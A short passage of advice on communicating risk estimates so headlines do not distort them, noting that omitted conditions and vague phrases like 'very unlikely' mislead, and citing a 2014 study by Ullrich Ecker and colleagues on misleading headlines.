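Leaving out a condition is probably the most serious omission, because it can turn advice about what to avoid into a prediction that nothing can be done. An overall figure like the researcher's 10% doesn't need a condition in the headline. In a statement that dismisses the risk, the number is the most important thing to include, because people read phrases such as "very unlikely" loosely.

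In experiments published in 2014, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that misleading headlines affected what people remembered or concluded even after they had read the whole article. Speakers can't control the headline, but they can make a good one easier to write by putting the outcome, date and number in one short sentence that begins with "I think".
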